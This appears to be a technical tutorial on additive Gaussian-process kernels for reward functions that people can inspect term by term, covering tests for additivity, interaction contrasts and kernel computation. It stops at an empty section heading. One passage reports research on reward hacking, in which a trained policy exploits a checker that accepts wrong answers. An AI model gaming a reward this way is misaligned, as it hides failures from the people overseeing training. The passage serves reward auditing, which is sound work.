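# Additive and structured kernels for reward functions that can be inspected piece by piece

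## What an additive reward function is

An additive reward function scores a state, outcome or trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) by adding the outputs of several small functions, each of which takes one or a few measured quantities, called features. As with any reward function, an agent trains or plans to get as high a score as it can. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) gives average speed and the minimum distance to the closest car as example features of a driving trajectory.

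The common alternative is a monolithic neural reward, a single network that takes all the inputs jointly and returns one number. It has no separate terms to inspect, whereas a person can plot each term of an additive reward on its own. But additive rewards are less expressive, because some preferences don't fit into a sum of small functions, as an example with only four numbers can show.

Take a delivery robot with two binary features: its speed (slow or fast) and the state of the corridor (crowded or clear). Suppose the people in the building would score its trips like this:

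| | Crowded | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 2 |
| Fast | 0 | 4 |

Suppose people don't mind whether a slow robot is in an empty corridor or a full one, but consider a fast robot hazardous in a full corridor and welcome in an empty one. A table can list the reward for each combination of speed and crowding, and anyone can check the reward by reading it. With ten features of ten values each, the table would have ten billion entries, too many for a person to fill in, so the numbers would have to come from another source.

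### Learning a reward, and reading it before use

Designers can write a reward formula by hand, and they do for simple tasks. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 to any action near the junction that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, and −1 to any action that does the opposite. This formula covers speed matching but leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind. Each gap needs more terms, which have to be tuned against the existing ones.

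Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations instead of tuning. The learner watches an expert, assumes that the expert acts roughly optimally, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. One well-known application in Arora and Doshi's survey recovered a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features. However, many reward functions explain the same demonstrations, including the useless one that gives zero to everything.

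People also can't always demonstrate the behavior they want. Robot arms with many joints are hard to steer by hand, and Bıyık and colleagues cite driving studies in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. They instead show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. Comparing trajectories is much easier than demonstrating one, but each answer gives at most one bit of information.

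Either way, the resulting function fits some data, but it may do so for the wrong reasons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a learner that watches people drive. The brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the learner gives a positive reward to braking while the light is on, even though the light is not why people brake.

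They also found real cases. In one experiment they trained a reward network on small greyscale images of a grid where an agent walks to a goal block. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise, and the network matched it closely on ordinary transitions. But saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, suggested that the network was returning 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. The two rules agree when there is exactly one goal, because an agent standing on it hides it. To tell them apart, the researchers built some transitions by hand. The network returned a value close to 1 when the picture had no goal, and close to 0 when it had two goals and the agent covered one of them.

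Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out two problems with checking a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Training can be very expensive, and when the agent behaves badly, nobody can tell whether the reward or the training is at fault. The grid experiment shows a third problem, which is that an agent may behave well even though its reward is wrong. Agents that Michaud and colleagues trained on the wrong reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the right one, even with two goals in the grid. But if the grid contained an object that deletes goal blocks, the wrong reward would send an agent straight to it.

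Optimisation tends to find such faults. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation that raises the learned reward while lowering the unobserved true preference. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a simulation of this with a neural policy and an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. As training went on, the acceptance rate and the share of hacked answers rose together, and correctness eventually fell. The training signal did not show the decline because it scored correct answers and wrongly accepted ones the same. This result is evidence that a rising score is a poor sign of improvement. It is not evidence that reading a reward function reveals its faults, because the study's audits check answers instead.

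### The sum and its components

A first-order additive reward over features $x_1, \dots, x_D$ has the form

$$R(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(x_d),$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $f_d$ is a component, a function of one feature alone. A shape plot is the graph of one component against its feature. The $f_d$ can bend in any way the data call for, and this is what separates the form from a linear reward, where every component is a straight line.

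Statisticians call this form a generalised additive model, or GAM. "Generalised" refers to a link function, which lets the sum predict something like the log-odds of an event instead of the quantity itself. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) used a GAM to recover clinicians' goals from records of how they treated patients. A linear reward would be too restrictive here because a doctor wants body temperature between about 36 and 38 degrees, and a linear reward can only favour hotter or colder. A GAM component can rise to a plateau and fall again.

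An interaction is the part of a reward that depends on several features jointly and cannot be written as a sum of functions of fewer features. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) uses prices to show when features interact. A sun-roof adds roughly a fixed amount to the price of a car, so it can have its own component. A house's size and building materials need a shared component because they affect its price jointly.

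The robot's table has an interaction because going fast adds 2 points in a clear corridor and subtracts 2 in a crowded one. A first-order sum has to give speed the same effect in both. Suppose a learner assumes a first-order sum and sees every outcome except the fast trip in a clear corridor. Going fast lowers the score by 2 in a crowded corridor, so the learner subtracts 2 from the slow trip's score in a clear corridor and predicts 2 − 2 = 0 for the fast one. The true score is 4, the highest in the table.

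This kind of extrapolation is also the main statistical reason to use additive models. Duvenaud and colleagues generated data from a sum of two sine functions, trained an additive model only on an L-shaped strip of the input space, and tested it on a region with a peak far from any training point. The model recovered both sine functions and so predicted the peak. Three cells of the robot's table also form a small L, but the same inference fails there because the robot's true reward is not a sum.

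The obvious fix is to let some components take two features. A single component of speed and crowding together can represent the whole robot table. But a component that takes every feature is a monolithic reward again, which can't be inspected piece by piece. The number of possible components also grows quickly, with 45 pairs for just ten features. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that people commonly stop at pairs to keep the computation manageable and the result readable.

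### Gaussian processes and kernels

Estimating the components between and beyond the data points requires an assumption about their shape. A Gaussian process (GP) expresses this assumption as a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, and so determines which functions are likely.

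Suppose the reward depends only on the robot's distance to the nearest person, in metres, with kernel $k(d, d') = \exp(-(d-d')^2/2)$. The rewards at two distances 10 centimetres apart have covariance 0.995, so they are almost certainly close to each other. At 3 metres apart the covariance is 0.011, so knowing the reward at one distance is almost no help in predicting the reward at the other. Functions drawn from this GP are smooth and change over a metre or so. If the designer increases the length scale from 1 metre to 10, the covariance at 3 metres rises to 0.96, and functions drawn from the GP usually change very little across a room.

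*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) lists several reasons to use GPs for preferences. GPs need no fixed formula for the reward, have few tunable parameters and so can work with small datasets, and attach an uncertainty to each prediction. On a shape plot, this uncertainty appears as an error band around the curve.

GPs also add up neatly. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be independent GPs with kernels $k_1$ and $k_2$, and pick any finite set of inputs. The values of $f_1$ at those inputs form a normal vector, and so do the values of $f_2$. The sum of two independent normal vectors is normal, and since this holds for every finite set of inputs, $f_1 + f_2$ is a GP by definition. Its kernel follows from expanding the covariance:

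$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_1(x)+f_2(x),\; f_1(x')+f_2(x')\big) = k_1(x,x') + k_2(x,x').$$

The two cross terms, $\mathrm{Cov}(f_1(x), f_2(x'))$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(f_2(x), f_1(x'))$, are zero because the processes are independent. If $k_1$ depends only on speed and $k_2$ only on crowding, every function drawn from the summed process is a first-order additive reward. The designer only has to add the two kernels to get this structure, and the rest of the method stays the same.

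The structure is strict, as the robot shows. Let each feature have a kernel equal to 1 when two trips share its value and 0 when they don't, and let both processes have mean zero. The summed kernel then counts shared features: 2 for a trip with itself, 1 for two trips that differ in one feature, 0 for two that differ in both. Now consider the quantity

$$\big(R_{\text{fast, clear}} - R_{\text{slow, clear}}\big) - \big(R_{\text{fast, crowded}} - R_{\text{slow, crowded}}\big),$$

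which is zero exactly when speed has the same worth in both corridors. Its variance is four variances of 2 minus eight covariances of 1, which is 0. Every reward drawn from this process therefore has no interaction at all, while the robot's table gives 2 − (−2) = 4. More data would not help, since the kernel ruled the true reward out before any data arrived. A third independent GP, over speed and crowding jointly, would let it back in.

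All of these parts are old by machine learning standards. Additive regression existed by the early 1980s, and *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) extended it to any likelihood-based regression model by replacing the linear predictor with a sum of smooth functions. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) applied Gaussian processes (GPs) to preference data, using a hidden utility function to explain which option a person picks. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun applied GPs to inverse reinforcement learning, and Duvenaud and colleagues published additive GPs, which allow interactions of every order. The combinations came later. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet used a generalized additive model in inverse reinforcement learning to extract an expert's goals.

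Reward functions can also be written in readable forms other than sums. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward as program code and refines it by evolutionary search. Other researchers learn rewards as decision trees or logical formulas, and *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that such forms can hurt performance. This concern also applies to sums.

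### What an audit has to achieve

A reader may be able to plot every part of a model and still not understand it. Zhang and colleagues urge caution about calling additive models interpretable, partly because quite different sets of components can give nearly the same predictions. It is more useful to judge a reward by what a reader can do with it. An additive reward is easier to audit than a neural one if a reader can more reliably predict which of two outcomes it scores higher, find a planted fault, and say which component to change.

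The sum helps most directly with prediction. If two trips differ only in speed, every component that doesn't involve speed adds the same amount to both scores, so the reader can compare the trips using only the shape plot for speed. A monolithic network doesn't allow this, because the effect of speed may depend on all the other features.

How to find and fix a fault in the reward depends on whether it lies in one feature's component or in a combination of features. Suppose someone flips the crowding component of a first-order reward, so that the robot gets more reward in crowded corridors. That component's shape plot then slopes the wrong way, which shows that it is the one to change. But if the fault is in a single cell of the robot's table, such as a fast trip through a crowd scoring 5 instead of 0, no single-feature component can fix it without changing other cells. Subtracting 5 from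 "fast" corrects the bad cell but lowers the fast trip in a clear corridor from 4 to −1, and subtracting 5 from "crowded" lowers the slow trip through a crowd from 2 to −3. The repair needs a component that takes both features.

All three abilities concern scores, and working out an agent's behaviour from them takes a further step. Potential shaping adds to the reward the discounted value of a state function at the next state minus its value at the current state. This can make a reward look completely different without changing the optimal policy. Jenner and Gleave showed this in a grid where a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere became hard to read once they added shaping. A reader may therefore flag an oddity that has no effect on what an optimal agent does. Michaud and colleagues still expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies, because a goal such as "get to the airport"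 is simpler than the route. They argue for this but don't measure it, and their argument is weaker when the reward is a network that nobody can take apart.

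## Testing whether the preferences can be written as a sum

In a first-order sum, each feature has the same effect on the reward whatever values the other features take. A designer can check whether people's preferences have this property before fitting a reward function. Economists and psychologists worked out most of the conditions for it in the 1960s while studying utility functions, which represent a person's preferences by scoring outcomes, as reward functions do. The condition to check depends on the data, which may be a ranking of outcomes, choices between gambles, or how often people pick one option over another.

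### Conditions on rankings

A ranking that can be written as a sum must meet a basic condition called preferential independence. If two outcomes share the values of some features, changing those shared values must not change which outcome is better. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) gives the example of someone planning two dinners, who wants steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak. A score for tonight plus a score for tomorrow can't produce this pattern, because tomorrow's score is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels.

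Checking features one at a time isn't enough to show that preferences can be written as a sum. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, describe a school that marks students out of 100 in mathematics, physics and language. A higher mark in any one subject may always be better. But among students with 40 in mathematics, the school prefers 90 in physics and 60 in language to 60 in physics and 90 in language, because it wants some strength in science. Among students with 80 in mathematics, it prefers the reverse. No first-order sum fits these preferences, because the mathematics mark would add the same amount to both sides of each comparison, so changing it couldn't reverse the preference. To detect this kind of interaction, a designer has to trade two features off against each other while holding the third fixed, then repeat the comparison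 with the third at another value.

With only two features, a ranking can pass every such check and still not fit a sum. Fishburn's counterexample gives these scores to nine outcomes:

| First feature | Second feature = 1 | Second feature = 3 | Second feature = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The scores rise along every row and down every column, so preferential independence holds. Suppose some sum $f + g$ gave the same ranking. The two 4s tie, so $f(2) + g(1) = f(1) + g(3)$. The two 6s tie, so $f(1) + g(5) = f(3) + g(1)$. Adding these equations and cancelling leaves $f(2) + g(5) = f(3) + g(3)$, so the cells scoring 42 and 36 would also tie. They don't, so no such sum exists.

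This table violates the Thomsen condition, which matters mainly when there are just two features. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, restates and extends a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. If the features vary continuously, the ranking is continuous, and at least three features affect it, then preferential independence is enough to guarantee that a sum exists. If only two features affect the ranking, the Thomsen condition must hold as well. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published an algebraic version in 1964, and the subject is now called additive conjoint measurement. Instead of continuity, the algebraic version requires solvability, which roughly means that a person can adjust one feature until it exactly offsets a change in another.

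Many reward features are on/off switches, which nobody can adjust in this way. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that guaranteeing an additive form takes at least three solvable features if the designer relies on independence alone, or two if the Thomsen condition also holds. With fewer, some rankings pass the tests but have no additive form. Neither theorem therefore guarantees an additive form for a robot with one continuous feature and several switches.

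Exact conditions exist for features with finitely many levels, but they form an endless series of longer and longer cancellation arguments like the one above. Fishburn recommends two practical checks instead. The designer can try to construct a violation, or can write each stated preference as an inequality between sums and see whether the system has a solution. A linear programming solver can do the second check, but people sometimes give careless answers, and a single one may make the system unsolvable.

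### Gambles and choice frequencies need more than a ranking

Applying an increasing function to a reward preserves its ranking of outcomes and can turn other formulas into sums. Luce and Narens (1983) note that classical physics usually represents such structures as products, and that taking logarithms gives an equally satisfactory additive scale. Suppose a cleaning robot scores 1 or 3 for thoroughness and 1 or 3 for coverage, and its reward is the product of the two scores. The four possible rewards are 1, 3, 3 and 9. Their logarithms are 0, 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20, which rank the outcomes identically and form a first-order sum, since raising either score from 1 to 3 always adds 1.10.

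But gambles can rank differently on the two scales. On the original scale, a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes has an expected reward of 5, which is higher than a guaranteed reward of 3. On the logarithmic scale, the coin flip and the guaranteed outcome are both worth 1.10. Taking logarithms can therefore change what an agent does if it maximises expected reward.

The corresponding condition for gambles is additive independence. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) defines it as indifference between any two gambles that give each single feature the same probabilities. For two features, coin flips are enough to test it. In Fishburn's bridge-building example, one coin flip gives either a cost of \$100 million with completion in 4 years or a different cost and completion time. The other swaps the completion times. Someone with an additive utility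 is indifferent between the two.

The delivery robot's reward fails this test. A coin flip between a fast trip in a clear corridor and a slow trip in a crowded one is worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3. A coin flip between a slow trip in a clear corridor and a fast trip in a crowded one is worth (2 + 0)/2 = 1. In both gambles the robot goes fast half the time and finds the corridor clear half the time, so an additive reward would give them equal value.

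Most reward learning uses comparisons rather than gambles, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference in their rewards. Here too, the designer can't transform the rewards to make them additive, because the frequency of each answer determines the size of a reward difference as well as its sign. With the cleaning robot's original rewards, better thoroughness is worth 2 points at low coverage and 6 at high coverage, so people should choose it 88% of the time at low coverage and 99.8% at high coverage. With the logarithms, they should choose it 75% of the time at both. Bradley–Terry therefore requires the reward itself to be additive, not just some transformation of it.

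### The interaction contrast

For the delivery robot, the designer needs to ask only two questions, many times each. The first is whether a fast trip is preferable to a slow one in a clear corridor, and the second is the same question for a crowded corridor. The interaction contrast is the log-odds of choosing "fast" in the clear corridor minus the log-odds of choosing it in the crowded one. A first-order sum requires this difference to be zero.

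If people answer according to Bradley–Terry, the log-odds match the effects of speed in the robot's table, 2 and −2, so the contrast is 4. With 50 answers for each corridor, about 44 people would choose "fast" when it is clear and about 6 when it is crowded. The estimated contrast is then

$$\ln\frac{44}{6} - \ln\frac{6}{44} \approx 3.98,$$

and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{44} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{44}} \approx 0.62.$$

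The estimate is more than six standard errors from zero, so a hundred answers are plenty to reject the first-order sum.

Smaller interactions are much harder to detect. Suppose the log-odds were 0.25 and −0.25, for a contrast of 0.5. With 50 answers per corridor, the standard error would be about 0.4, so the test would usually miss the interaction. Detecting it 80% of the time at the 5% significance level takes about 250 answers per corridor. A contrast near zero in a small study is therefore only weak evidence that the preferences can be written as a sum.

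The test is fairly robust to wrong assumptions about how people answer. If the reward is additive, "fast" beats "slow" by the same margin in both corridors, so the choice rates should match even if the curve that converts margins to choice rates isn't the Bradley–Terry one. Differences between people don't create a false contrast as long as the same people, or random halves of one group, answer both questions. But if office staff answer about the clear corridor and nurses about the crowded one, the contrast may only show that nurses are more cautious. People may also answer more carelessly about one corridor, which pulls its log-odds towards zero and can produce a contrast even without an interaction.

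Carelessness of that kind can't reverse a preference, though, and the delivery robot's data show a reversal. People favour "fast" in one corridor and "slow" in the other, and each log-odds is more than four standard errors from zero. A sum can't represent this, because it makes "fast" either better in both corridors or worse in both, and any transformation that preserves the ranking also preserves the reversal. The cleaning robot's contrast is also 4 (9 − 3 − 3 + 1), but its preferences don't reverse. Its designer could therefore fit a first-order sum and use its exponential as the reward, which turns each component into a multiplier that people can still read. The delivery robot's designer can't do this and must either add a component that takes both features or change the features.

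### How many numbers each structure needs

Allowing every interaction would avoid the problem, but the number of quantities to learn would become very large. With five features at five levels each, every feature needs 4 numbers, one for each level other than a baseline. Each of the 10 pairs of features needs another 4 × 4 = 16, one for each independent interaction contrast between them. The constant drops out because comparisons only reveal differences in reward.

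| Largest component allowed | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| One feature | 20 |
| Two features | 180 |
| Three features | 820 |
| Four features | 2,100 |
| Five features (no restriction) | 3,124 |

A Gaussian process doesn't estimate all these numbers separately, because its kernel ties neighbouring levels together, but the data or the kernel must still determine each one. Including all pairs also gives the reader 10 two-way charts to inspect in addition to the 5 shape plots. Adding only two chosen pairs to the first-order sum brings the total to 52 numbers, so it helps to find out which pairs matter.

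Testing every pair can produce false positives. Even if there were no interactions, tests at the 5% level would flag about eight of the 160 contrasts in this example.

The designer can also use the contrast to test whether components with at most two features each are enough. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that a function is a sum of such components exactly when the contrast between any two features doesn't depend on the other features. Their theorem also covers larger components, using higher-order contrasts. So the designer can repeat the speed and crowding questions with the robot carrying a tray of drinks. If the contrast is still 4, this is evidence that a component of speed and crowding is enough. If it drops to 1, the reward needs a component that takes speed, crowding and load together.

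### Overlapping groups of features

Fishburn's generalised additive independence, which he proposed in 1967, covers any choice of groups, including groups that share features. The condition is indifference between any two gambles that give each *group* of features the same joint probabilities. If the groups are $I_1, \dots, I_m$, it holds exactly when the reward is a sum

$$R(x) = f_{I_1}(x_{I_1}) + \dots + f_{I_m}(x_{I_m}),$$

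where $x_{I_j}$ means the values of the features in group $I_j$. With one feature per group, this is the first-order sum again.

Fishburn also showed how to build the components from the rewards of particular outcomes. Choose any reference outcome, and write $x[I]$ for the outcome that keeps the values of $x$ for the features in $I$ and takes reference values for all the others. For three groups, the construction that Braziunas and Boutilier call the canonical decomposition is

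$$\begin{aligned}
f_{I_1} &= R(x[I_1]),\\
f_{I_2} &= R(x[I_2]) - R(x[I_1 \cap I_2]),\\
f_{I_3} &= R(x[I_3]) - R(x[I_1 \cap I_3]) - R(x[I_2 \cap I_3]) + R(x[I_1 \cap I_2 \cap I_3]).
\end{aligned}$$

Each line takes the reward of one group and subtracts the part already counted in earlier groups. The last term adds back the part that the third line would otherwise subtract twice. With more groups, the signs keep alternating in the same way.

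Suppose the delivery robot's groups are {speed, crowding} and {speed, load}, and the reference outcome is a slow trip in a clear corridor with an empty tray. The first component is the original table, which now describes trips with an empty tray. The second component is the change in score when there are drinks on the tray, so it is zero when the tray is empty. If people score both slow and fast trips with drinks in a clear corridor at 3, the second component is 3 − 2 = +1 for a slow trip and 3 − 4 = −1 for a fast one.

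These six scores determine the other two. Carrying drinks through a crowd must score 2 + 1 = 3 at slow speed and 0 − 1 = −1 at fast speed. Under Bradley–Terry, people should then choose the fast trip only about 2% of the time, which the designer can check. A much higher rate would mean the groups are wrong.

The canonical components are convenient for calculation but easy to misinterpret, because they depend on the reference outcome and the order of the groups, and other components add up to the same total. Grabisch and Labreuche give an example of a function that never decreases when a feature increases, but has a canonical component that does decrease.

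Knowing the groups also allows shorter questions. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, cite a limit of five or six features that people can meaningfully compare at once. Each of their questions therefore mentions only the features in one group and any others that share a group with them, with those others held at reference values. The remaining features can take any values, provided they are the same for both options. These questions rely on the groups being right, so they are a poor way to test them. When a question about speed and crowding leaves out the load, each person may imagine a different load on the tray. If load does interact with the other two, the answers will vary for a reason that the designer can't see. A test therefore has to specify the features that these questions omit, and vary them.

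### Redefining features to remove an interaction

Sometimes the interaction comes from the choice of features. The school's preferences don't fit a sum over mathematics, physics and language, but they do fit the language mark plus 1.5 times the better science mark. If both students have 40 in mathematics, the one with 90 in physics and 60 in language scores 195 and the other scores 180. If both have 80 in mathematics, the scores are 195 and 210. This sum reproduces both preferences, and the better science mark is as easy to understand as the two marks it replaces.

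Speed relative to clearance does something similar for the delivery robot. Let slow and fast be 1 and 2 metres per second, and let the nearest person be 1 metre away in the crowded corridor and 4 metres away in the clear one. Dividing speed by clearance gives a ratio that is high when the robot could reach someone quickly. At a ratio of 2, it is half a second away from the nearest person. A first-order sum over speed and this ratio reproduces the whole table:

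| Trip | Ratio | Speed component | Ratio component | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, crowded | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slow, clear | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fast, crowded | 2 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Fast, clear | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The ratio component applies no penalty while the robot is at least a second away from the nearest person, and a heavy one at half a second.

The speed component is now harder to use. Its shape plot rises, but going faster is sure to be better only if the ratio stays fixed. A robot that speeds up in a crowd changes both features, gaining 2 points from the speed component and losing 4 from the ratio component. To see this, the reader has to check two plots and remember how the features are related. With the original features and a joint component for speed and crowding, the reader could find the same answer in one small table.

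The fit in the table is also no evidence that the redefinition is right, because the four trips have four different ratios and a suitable ratio component could reproduce any four rewards. The designer needs new comparisons in which both options have the same ratio, such as a fast trip with 2 metres of clearance against a slow trip with 1 metre (a ratio of 1), and a fast trip with 1 metre against a slow trip with half a metre (a ratio of 2). The log-odds of choosing "fast" should be 2 in both comparisons. If they differ, the new features interact as well.

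A designer can make any reward additive by redefining its features enough. For example, the designer could train a neural network to rate how well the robot's speed suits its surroundings and use the rating as a single feature. The shape plot would then be a straight line, and the interaction between speed and crowding would be hidden inside the network. Dividing speed by clearance avoids this problem because anyone can recompute the feature by hand.

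## Writing the kernel

Once a designer has decided which features may interact, the kernel is where that decision takes effect. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen's additive kernels start from a base kernel for each feature, which compares two outcomes on that feature alone. Write $z_d = k_d(x_d, x'_d)$ for the base value of feature $d$. The kernels of first, second and $n$th order are

$$k_{1} = \sigma_1^2 \sum_{i} z_i, \qquad k_{2} = \sigma_2^2 \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j, \qquad k_{n} = \sigma_n^2 \sum_{i_1 < \dots < i_n} z_{i_1} z_{i_2} \cdots z_{i_n}.$$

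The full kernel is the sum of these terms up to some maximum order. Each order has one variance, $\sigma_n^2$, which sets how large its components tend to be before any data arrive.

Adding kernels adds independent functions, so every term in these sums corresponds to one component of the reward. The term $z_{\text{speed}}$ gives a function of speed, and $z_{\text{speed}}\,z_{\text{crowding}}$ gives a function of speed and crowding. It need not be a function of speed times a function of crowding. For example, if each base kernel is 1 when two trips match on its feature and 0 when they don't, the product is 1 only for a trip compared with itself, so the delivery robot's four rewards can take any values.

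The top order has a single term, the product of all $D$ base values. Suppose each base kernel is the squared-exponential $\exp(-(x_d - x'_d)^2/2\ell_d^2)$, where $\ell_d$ is the length scale. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

$$k_{D} = \sigma_D^2 \exp\Big(-\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{(x_d - x'_d)^2}{2\ell_d^2}\Big).$$

This is the Gaussian kernel, the usual choice for a GP that takes all its inputs jointly. A designer can therefore move from a GAM to a monolithic reward by shifting variance from the first-order term to the highest-order term.

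### Summing the terms quickly

Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so listing every term for every pair of outcomes would be slow. Duvenaud and colleagues avoid this with the Newton–Girard formulas, which compute the sum for each order from the sums for lower orders. Let $e_n$ be the sum of all products of $n$ different base values, with $e_0 = 1$. These sums are the coefficients of a polynomial:

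$$E(t) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} (1 + z_d t) = 1 + e_1 t + e_2 t^2 + \dots + e_D t^D.$$

Multiplying out the brackets means taking either 1 or $z_d t$ from each, and the coefficient of $t^n$ collects every way to take $n$ of the $z$s. Now take the logarithm and differentiate. For small $t$,

$$\frac{E'(t)}{E(t)} = \sum_{d} \frac{z_d}{1 + z_d t} = s_1 - s_2 t + s_3 t^2 - \dots, \qquad s_k = \sum_d z_d^k.$$

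Multiplying both sides by $E(t)$ and comparing the coefficients of $t^{n-1}$ gives the recursion:

$$n\,e_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k-1} e_{n-k}\, s_k.$$

Suppose two trips have base values of 0.9 for speed, 0.5 for crowding and 0.2 for load. The power sums are $s_1 = 1.6$, $s_2 = 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 1.10$ and $s_3 = 0.729 + 0.125 + 0.008 = 0.862$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
e_1 &= s_1 = 1.6,\\
e_2 &= \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 s_1 - s_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2.56 - 1.10) = 0.73,\\
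e_3 &= \tfrac{1}{3}(e_2 s_1 - e_1 s_2 + s_3) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1.168 - 1.76 + 0.862) = 0.09.
\end{aligned}$$

Multiplying the values directly gives the same results, 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73 for the pairs and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09 for all three. The kernel value is then $1.6\sigma_1^2 + 0.73\sigma_2^2 + 0.09\sigma_3^2$.

Tuning the length scales also requires derivatives, which the same trick provides. The derivative of $e_n$ with respect to $z_j$ is $e_{n-1}$ computed without feature $j$. In the example, $e_2$ changes by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 per unit change in the speed value.

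The alternating signs can reduce numerical precision when there are dozens of features. Multiplying the brackets of $E(t)$ together one at a time gives the same coefficients without subtraction, as long as the base values aren't negative.

### What the kernel costs to use

For $N$ outcomes, $D$ features and a maximum order of $R$, building the kernel matrix takes about $N^2DR$ steps, compared with $N^2D$ for the Gaussian kernel. Inverting either matrix takes about $N^3$. Five hundred comparisons between different trips involve 1,000 outcomes. With ten features and components of up to two features each, building the matrix takes roughly 20 million steps and inverting it takes a billion, so the additive structure adds little to the total computation.

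Larger datasets need much more memory and computation. A matrix for 100,000 outcomes has ten billion entries and fills 80 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Sparse methods summarise the function by its values at $M$ chosen inputs, called inducing points. For $N$ outcomes, this reduces the number of steps needed for inversion from about $N^3$ to about $NM^2$. With 100,000 outcomes and 500 inducing points, that is 25 billion steps instead of a million billion. However, *Fast Evaluation of Additive Kernels* (Wagner, Nestler and Stoll, 2024) points out that inducing-point methods and other fast approximations work well only with few features. Additive kernels suit these methods because each term uses only a few features.

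The same paper approximates each term by a sum of waves. Multiplying the kernel matrix by a vector then takes about $N \log N$ steps instead of $N^2$, and an iterative solver can use these multiplications instead of inverting the matrix. The number of waves limits how many features a component can have. At 32 waves per feature, a component of three features needs 32,768 coefficients and a component of four needs over a million.

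Wagner, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preconditioned Additive Gaussian Processes with Fourier Acceleration*, therefore allow at most three features per group and speed up the solver with an approximate inverse. They also put each feature in at most one group and give all groups the same length scale. One of their two grouping methods ranks the features by how informative each is about the output on its own, then groups them in that order, three at a time. Two features can both matter a lot without interacting, so these groups may be fine for prediction but still be the wrong ones to show an auditor.

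### A base kernel for each feature

Popular GP software deliberately has no default kernel. Duvenaud explains in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the choice of kernel determines almost everything about how a GP generalises. In an additive reward, the designer chooses a kernel separately for each feature.

| Kind of feature | Example | Base kernel | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Distance to the nearest person | $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$ | A smooth curve |
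| Linear | Energy used | $(x-c)(x'-c)$ | A straight line that crosses zero at $c$ |
| Periodic | Time of day | $\exp(-2\sin^2(\pi(x-x')/p)/\ell^2)$ | A curve that repeats every $p$ |
| Categorical | Type of floor | 1 if equal, otherwise $\rho$ (from 0 to 1) | One level per category |

The periodic kernel is useful for cyclic inputs such as the hour of a delivery. With a period of 24 hours and $\ell = 1$, the base value between 11:30 p.m. and 12:30 a.m. is 0.97. A squared-exponential kernel on the clock reading treats these times as 23 hours apart, which makes them practically independent.

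Squared-exponential components are extremely smooth, so they blur sharp thresholds. If people object strongly once the robot is within half a second of them, a long length scale spreads the drop in reward over safe distances too. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions. The roughest in common use, $\exp(-|x-x'|/\ell)$, gives continuous but jagged curves, which are harder to read. A designer can also add two kernels for one feature, such as a linear kernel for the trend and a smooth one for departures from it.

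People often know that a component should never decrease, for example that more clearance is never worse. No ordinary GP kernel guarantees this. The difference between the component's values at two clearances is normally distributed, so it has some chance of being negative unless its variance is zero. The designer has to add the constraint separately, for instance by conditioning the process on a positive slope at a grid of clearances. The result is no longer a GP, and fitting it requires an approximation. But the shape plot then can't slope downward at those points, so an auditor has one fewer fault to look for.

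A very long length scale flattens a component, which can remove an irrelevant feature from the reward. But a longer length scale does not necessarily mean a less important feature, as Binois and Wycoff warn in *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2022), so length scales are an unreliable way to rank features. For example, a component that climbs steadily from −5 to 5 has a long length scale because it is smooth, and it may still dominate the reward.

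### Variances and the maximum order

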